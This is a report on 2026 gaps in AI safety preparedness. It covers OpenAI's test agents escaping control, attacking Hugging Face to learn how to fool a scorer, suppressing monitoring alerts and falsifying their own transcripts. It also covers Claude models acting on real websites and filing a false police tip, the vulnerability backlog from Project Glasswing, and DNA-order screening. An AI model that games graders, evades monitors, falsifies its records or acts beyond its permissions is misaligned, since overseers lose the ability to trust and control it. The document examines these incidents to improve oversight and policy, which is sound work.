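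OpenAI has also put risky tests behind two independent layers of network controls and is specifying who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. The two-week training pause before Astra's release was part of the same response. OpenAI says the cost and delay to its research are significant, but it could evidently bear them.

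Even with better coverage, the monitors may not be reliable. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI could have extended its existing monitors to the July tests by itself, but making monitors that capable agents can't defeat is a research problem that perhaps no company has solved yet.

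### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI invited them to examine the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions, apart from cuts described in the text.

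The parties agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. It also left out the earlier episodes in training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the tests continue on 27 June, and the public has only OpenAI's word on the matters most relevant to preparedness.

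Within those limits, the investigation corrected OpenAI's first statement, which had explained the attack as a search for test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

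The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. These cases were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but future investigators can't assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

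The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then raised the total to about 1,300 after the team pointed out gaps. The team estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the research model. It also had far too much material to read in six days, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. The team caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it.

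The investigators say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this pressure affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some assessors longer-term access, but a company that can withdraw an invitation can still create the same pressure.

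### California's lawsuit

State governments could act without being invited. In August, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain cyber tests, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. The state still has to prove the claims in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

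Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of resisting his investigation, and says it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

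OpenAI's own report supports part of the claim about foreseeability. The company could not have known about every flaw in its test environment, but it had already found agents in control of a shared service on 5 July, and it restarted the tests two days later without understanding how the agents communicated. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret, because the cases may range from trivial to serious. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own alert started the inquiry. Both accounts are partly true, since OpenAI's alert concerned a different attack and Hugging Face's evidence helped to make the connection.

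California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court order someone to stop endangering the public (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Both legal grounds are older than frontier AI. Whether the state's newer law on frontier AI required OpenAI to report the incident is a separate question.

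California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up its profits from the risky ones and repay people who lost money. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to at most 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, and the order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more. The total would be much larger if the court counted each misled user separately.

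OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, and said that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. This is a weak defence of the July tests, because even if other labs have the same problem, OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on ExploitGym without their help.

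### Anthropic's disclosures

Pusateri was right that other companies have similar problems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its models also misbehaved in a British government test in July.

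In one case, also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

The false tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, yet Anthropic took much longer to tell the victim. A single form on a website leaves few traces, whereas hundreds of agents attacking a company set off alarms. Small incidents, which could give early warning, may therefore stay hidden for longer. Haiku 4.5 was also an old, small model by then, so a company can't limit its monitoring to its most capable systems. Anthropic cut off internet access without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which shows that a company can close part of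 the gap in preparedness on its own.

### Which gaps OpenAI could have closed alone

| Step | Gap | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Persistent agents received tasks that might be impossible, with no safe way to stop | OpenAI |
| Prevent | The tests lacked safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere | OpenAI |
| Detect | Reasoning monitors did not cover the tests, and early sightings did not reach incident leaders | OpenAI, though monitors that agents can't defeat need more research |
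| Report | Hugging Face learned the source nine days after the break-in | OpenAI for faster notice; all companies for a shared warning channel |
| Investigate | Outsiders could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them | Government |
| Contain | Staff let a test continue in June and took hours to stop the tests in July | OpenAI |
| Recover | Hugging Face had to repair its own systems | Hugging Face; outside help for victims with fewer resources |

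OpenAI was partly responsible for how late Hugging Face was notified. It told Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the break-in, so most of the delay came from slow detection. But it could have warned Hugging Face in May, when agents were already using other people's login tokens there, and its report mentions no such warning.

By 20 July Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, but no established way to ask all AI developers to check their logs. With a shared channel, it might have reached OpenAI's security team by 16 July, when it published its disclosure. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests before agents attacked its own systems on 19 July. No single developer can create such a channel, because a victim who doesn't know whose model is responsible needs to reach all of them.

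Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's published research on agents that evade supervision. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds gives its opponents more evidence than a less careful rival does. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents anyway, so this disadvantage does not always deter disclosure. It is likely to matter most for small incidents that the victims would never discover by themselves. Requiring every developer to report incidents would remove some of the advantage of staying quiet.

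The lack of a compulsory investigation is a clearer case of a system shortfall. OpenAI could have given METR and Redwood a wider remit and is responsible for not doing so, but no company can give outsiders the power to investigate it against its will. California has that power in law, through its subpoenas, but if Bonta's account is accurate, four months after the attack the state had obtained less useful evidence than three invited researchers got in six days. Legal authority alone would not be enough, because a public investigator would also need its own technical staff and computing power to do the same work without the company's help. The researchers had 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, and they depended on OpenAI for both the computing power and the model they used.

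## Project Glasswing and the backlog of software repairs

When OpenAI's agents took over a shared service in July, OpenAI could block the weakness on its own network, but it needed JFrog, the software's developer, to repair it for everyone else. This kind of weakness, called a vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the computer. The person who finds a vulnerability usually can't fix it and has to rely on the developer, who can't make users install the fix.

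### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team that looks after the code. The maintainer checks the report, writes a patch (corrected code), tests it and releases it, and users then install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw. Many flaws also get a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

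Much of the world's software is open source, which means anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such software (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for 2 November 2026 shrink at each step.

| Step | Who does it | Anthropic's open-source findings |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | Researchers, AI models, attackers | 37,966 candidates |
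| Confirm that it is real | Security firms that Anthropic hires | 6,009 real flaws among 6,376 checked |
| Report it | Anthropic and those firms | 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an outside check |
| Check the report | Maintainers | 3,635 replies |
| Write and release a patch | Maintainers | 629 patches |
| Install the patch | Hospitals, banks and everyone else who runs the software | No figure |

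### The restricted model and what it found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and the company still had to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing.

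Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It widened the programme in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it moved the members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

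Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In a May update on the project, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

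Observers disagree about how much of this was due to the new model. The security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data and objected that the company withheld the details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates two skills that are often confused in this debate, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that turns a known flaw into an attack.

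The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, particularly in simulated multi-stage attacks.

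Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had added to the discovery of flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

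Schneier's dismissal is therefore defensible on finding flaws but goes too far on exploiting them. If widely available models can find flaws almost as well as Mythos, maintainers would have faced a flood of reports even if Anthropic had never built it.

### How far repair lags behind discovery

In the best-known measure of the backlog, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked fixed. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had marked just 15 more fixes since early September while adding nearly 12,000 findings.

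The figure of 4% is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 was only the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". Maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that the figure is too low, since it had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement. The count also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed without telling anyone.

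Most of the reports were also still within the usual 90 days, because Anthropic had added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries since 8 September.

Even so, the age of the reports can't explain the whole backlog. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November, all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to them, 61% would still have been open. Some of the reports were wrong, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them unchecked at the maintainers' request. If 56% of the unchecked reports were false alarms, the share that curl found in a later batch, about 965 of the flaws were real, and over a third of those would still have had no patch. Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

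Between May and November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of open reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

False alarms and exaggerated severity ratings slow the queue. Poireault reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who can't trust the severity rating has to read every report in full. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be submitted publicly because of the "avalanche" from all sources.

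Many new flaws are being found outside Glasswing. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November and traced 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Software companies are also releasing more patches. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing for some time. Companies with paid engineers and control over their own code can evidently speed up repairs, but their customers then have more patches to test and install.

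Attackers have so far exploited very few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442, or 0.45%. That is reassuring, but most of the 442 have been public for only a few months, and attackers may not yet know of the unpatched flaws, whose details are still secret. Secrecy does not fully protect those flaws, because others may find them independently. Anthropic's ledger had two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later. Some may be repeat finds by Anthropic's own models, but VulnCheck takes them as a sign that others are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. The count includes only finds by defenders, because an attacker who found the same flaw would keep quiet about it.

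### How long defenders have

Defenders need to repair software before attackers get models as good as the ones that found the flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

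These estimates leave little time for repairs. The usual convention gives a maintainer up to 90 days to write a patch and users another 45 days to install it, or four and a half months in all. That leaves seven to eleven weeks to spare if attackers get an equivalent model after six or seven months, but it is too slow if they get one after four. Many of the flaws that Anthropic reported by May still had no patch in November, more than five months later, so they have already missed the four-month deadline.

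A developer's safeguards provide little protection once such a model is public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found that its cyber skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

Releasing a patch creates a second, much shorter deadline, because attackers can see from the corrected code where the flaw was. Using that information to build an attack used to require scarce expertise. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The model produced working exploits for eight, each in under six hours. Organisations often can't install patches that fast, because they need to test them first to avoid crashes and may have to take systems offline. Anthropic concluded that anyone who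 has yet to install a patch faces a much larger threat than before.

Attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn security fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had done this with the fixes for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users, so even someone who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed.

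### Possible remedies and who would pay

The most direct remedy is to pay maintainers. Of Anthropic's original commitments, $4 million went to open-source organisations and up to $100 million to free use of its model. That put most of the money into finding flaws, although Anthropic reported in May that the bottleneck had moved to confirming and fixing them. Usage credits also cost the company less than a donation of the same face value.

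Any company that relies on open-source code would benefit from better maintenance, but each would prefer that another paid for it, as with the five firms in the earlier example. In OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a global surge in defence, but signing it doesn't oblige them to contribute. A levy on large software and cloud companies would spread the cost more reliably, and public grants would make sense for code that hospitals and governments depend on.

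Money could also pay for coordination. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an effort to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, discovered both independently. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. This is close to an ideal response, but the coalition took two months to handle two flaws, and Anthropic alone has thousands of open reports.

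AI can do some of the repair work. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in all of Glasswing by November. Anthropic says this is mainly because the customers were fixing their own code and didn't need anyone's permission. In November, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to develop fixes as well as find flaws. AI developers could pay for the computing power and send a tested patch with every report. Maintainers would still have to review each patch, because a careless one can break other features or introduce a new vulnerability.

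Mathematical proof could prevent some flaws from arising. A machine-checkable proof can show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives. Such proofs have historically taken years of expert work, about 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel. AI that could write them would make the method practical for far more software. A proof covers only the stated property, so the software may still have other flaws. Proofs also have to be redone when the code changes, so someone has to keep paying for them. The AI developers are the obvious candidates to fund this work while the method is new, followed later by the companies that sell products built on the code.

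Another approach is to give more defenders access to the best models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. OpenAI bears the cost, partly by providing its own products, and may gain long-term customers. Access alone does little for the weakest organisations. A small hospital needs a technician to install patches at least as much as it needs a model to find more flaws. TechInformed notes that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run such models and may have to rely on outside security providers, which then become attractive targets.

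Governments could also require software vendors to fix serious flaws within a set time and to support their products for longer. Vendors have too little reason to hurry because their customers suffer most of the damage from a break-in. A rule that applied to all vendors would also stop the slow ones from undercutting the careful ones. Vendors would pass much of the cost on to customers. The duty should fall on companies that sell products containing open-source code, rather than on the volunteers who maintain that code, because volunteers threatened with fines might stop maintaining it.

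AI companies would need to be covered too. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), the firm Alt Security describes dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Amazon Web Services had developed some of the affected software. Fixes existed for five flaws that the researchers had made public, but not for many that they had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the five repairs, or the researchers may have waited for fixes before going public. In either case, a shortage of volunteers can't be the only cause of delay.

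In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint of 21 October 2026, OpenAI argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong offensive abilities spread. It wants governments to require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to strengthen public institutions and encourage investment in cybersecurity. OpenAI lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among the problems that have lasted for decades.

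AI companies would pay to secure their own systems, which OpenAI failed to do before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Businesses and public services would pay to secure theirs, and taxpayers would pay for stronger public institutions. The diagnosis fits the evidence from Glasswing, but a hospital with no spare staff can't meet a new legal duty unless funding comes with it. OpenAI also sells cybersecurity models, so it could receive some of the public money spent on defence. That is a reason to fund maintainers and technicians directly as well as buying AI tools, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

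### What Anthropic could not fix alone

Anthropic has clearly fallen short in some parts of this work. By November, the security firms it hired had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 may be duplicates or may have reached maintainers in other ways, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. A company that could offer $100 million in credits could hire more reviewers. It could also correct its models' inflated severity ratings and keep its ledger up to date.

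Anthropic's new scanning service moves some of this work back to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans by the company's strongest models, and maintainers can choose to sort through the results themselves. The service is voluntary, and some maintainers prefer to get everything at once. But Anthropic adopted it after its own staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and a volunteer project is even less likely to have enough people to review the results.

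Even if Anthropic fixed all of this, most of the gap would remain. Faster reporting would lengthen the maintainers' queue, and some of them had asked the company in May to slow down. Anthropic could pay the maintainers itself, but its rivals and every other user of the code would benefit without paying. It could also stop looking for flaws, but they would still be in the software when an open-weight model became good enough to find them. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders several months, but Anthropic had no power to make anyone use them. Once a patch is ready, the hospital still has to find a quiet hour to take its records system offline and install it.

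## Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can stop a biological attack that an AI developer failed to prevent, roughly as software maintainers do with cyberattacks. A model can offer advice on making a dangerous virus or toxin, but anyone who follows the advice still needs physical materials, usually including synthetic DNA, which laboratories often order online.

The customer sends the supplier a DNA sequence, the string of letters that spells out a piece of genetic code, and the supplier makes the DNA. Before shipping it, the supplier can use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and can have staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Both checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

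Staff of Sentinel Bio wrote *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points at which someone might block an attack and found none as promising. Unlike the purchase of a pipette, which anyone might make, a DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want. Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity work, including screening projects, so it has a stake in this conclusion. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the argument depends on what AI might soon make possible.

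### How much AI models help

The largest public trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models helped novices little. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

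The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the results were also compatible with no benefit.

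Models help far more with problems that people can solve at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

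The experts in that comparison had no AI, so it doesn't show how much a model helps someone who is already skilled. This gap matters because experts have the practical skills that most of the novices in the laboratory lacked. The laboratory result is also old, since Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial, would bet that it is the last of its kind to find no substantial benefit.

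Developers try to limit this help by blocking dangerous requests and restricting who can use their least guarded models. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is generally available, while biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Vetting customers makes sense because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. But developers' safeguards have often been weak. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

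These safeguards do not apply to open-weight models, because a developer's filters usually run on its own servers and it cannot vet the people who download a copy. A check by the DNA supplier still applies to all of those people.

### The repair of the screening software

AI can also weaken suppliers' screening. In 2023, Microsoft researchers and a colleague tested whether screening software would recognise a toxin that AI had redesigned. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, nearly all the sequences they sent to four DNA companies passed.

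The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. It tested the software on a much larger set of variants of hazardous proteins, more than 75,000 according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands of them got through. After the repair, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

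Rival vendors of screening software worked together to fix the problem after the Microsoft team shared it with them. They updated their products and took part in a second trial. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that four DNA companies helped to test the software and develop the fixes. The vendors had good reason to cooperate because an attacker turned away by one DNA supplier could have gone to another that used unrepaired software. They finished the work before the study was published, much as PHP's maintainers and their partners prepared protections before disclosing the two critical flaws.

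The 3% may overstate the remaining danger, because the sequences were computer predictions and nobody knows whether the proteins would work. IFP reports that harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. The figure may also understate the danger, because the study used design tools from around 2023. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), a review of screening around the world, notes that later tests on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences found large differences between the repaired screening products. Repairs also have no effect at suppliers that don't use the software.

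### How many suppliers screen

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, keeps a map of the world's DNA suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works at IBBIS, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, which leaves over 90% without it. The share of DNA sold without checks is probably much lower, because most large suppliers screen and some small ones may screen without advertising it.

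The main voluntary scheme is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include large American, European and Chinese companies. Membership does not guarantee that a company screens orders well. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that suppliers should have flagged. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Researchers disputed the test's method, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support its general finding.

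IBBIS has no power to make suppliers screen orders, but it tries to make screening easier to adopt. It provides an open-source screening tool and works with other groups on common standards, including the minimum that a supplier should know about its customers. Its Swiss base is meant to reassure suppliers that it doesn't serve any one government.

Good screening software achieves little if few suppliers use it. Suppose that 10% of suppliers screen orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. Screening would then stop 9.7% of attackers who choose a supplier at random and try once. If 80% of suppliers screened, it would stop 77.6%. If attackers could try three times, screening would have to work every time, and it would stop about 0.1% of them at the lower coverage and 47% at the higher. Reporting a blocked first attempt to the police could prevent the other two.

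In IFP's own model, which includes deterrence and arrests, small gains at low coverage also achieve almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen, and IFP wants over 80% to do so by 2030. It also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen. The new US policy makes that harder, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that laboratories know where they may buy.

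### The rules in late 2026

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the rules in several countries. None of these governments yet requires every supplier in its market to screen orders.

| Place | Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Laboratories with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that sell to them | Issued on 5 November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
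| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | All suppliers and users, but compliance is voluntary | Published; mandatory screening is a stated priority |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled |
| China | No national rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily | No national rule |

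The US policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mostly on suppliers' word that they screened orders. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new requirements. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of genetic code) with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

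The policy does not cover laboratories without federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, such laboratories carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

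The EU's proposal is broader and carries fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. But screening is a small part of a large bill, and disputes over other parts could delay it. In June 2026 ministers were divided over the bill's proposed extension of drug companies' monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). Screening could be delayed in New Zealand for a similar reason, since the bill there stalled over its rules on genetic modification.

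### Objections to screening

Suppliers object to the cost of screening. Software that checks sequences is cheap or free, so most of the expense comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study that put this at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and found the AI-assisted check at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7–20% to a new customer's first order and the AI-assisted check under 2%. Even so, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warns that voluntary screening gives an advantage to companies that skip it. IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is.

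False alarms are a harder problem because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten of a million orders are malicious, and the software catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 10,000 false alarms, or a thousand for every malicious order. Suppliers therefore can't refuse every order that is flagged. They need to ask customers about flagged orders, and the FBI needs enough staff to sort through the reports it will receive under the US policy. Clearer standards would help. A voluntary group of suppliers and scientists has already classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and NIST is to maintain an official list.

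Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, could let users bypass suppliers altogether. The US policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography can make screening work even on machines with no internet connection. In comments to *Science*, summarised by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that machines already in use are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these older machines but doesn't require them to. There are still few benchtop synthesisers, so the problem will be cheaper to fix now than later. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, know of nobody who works on it full-time.

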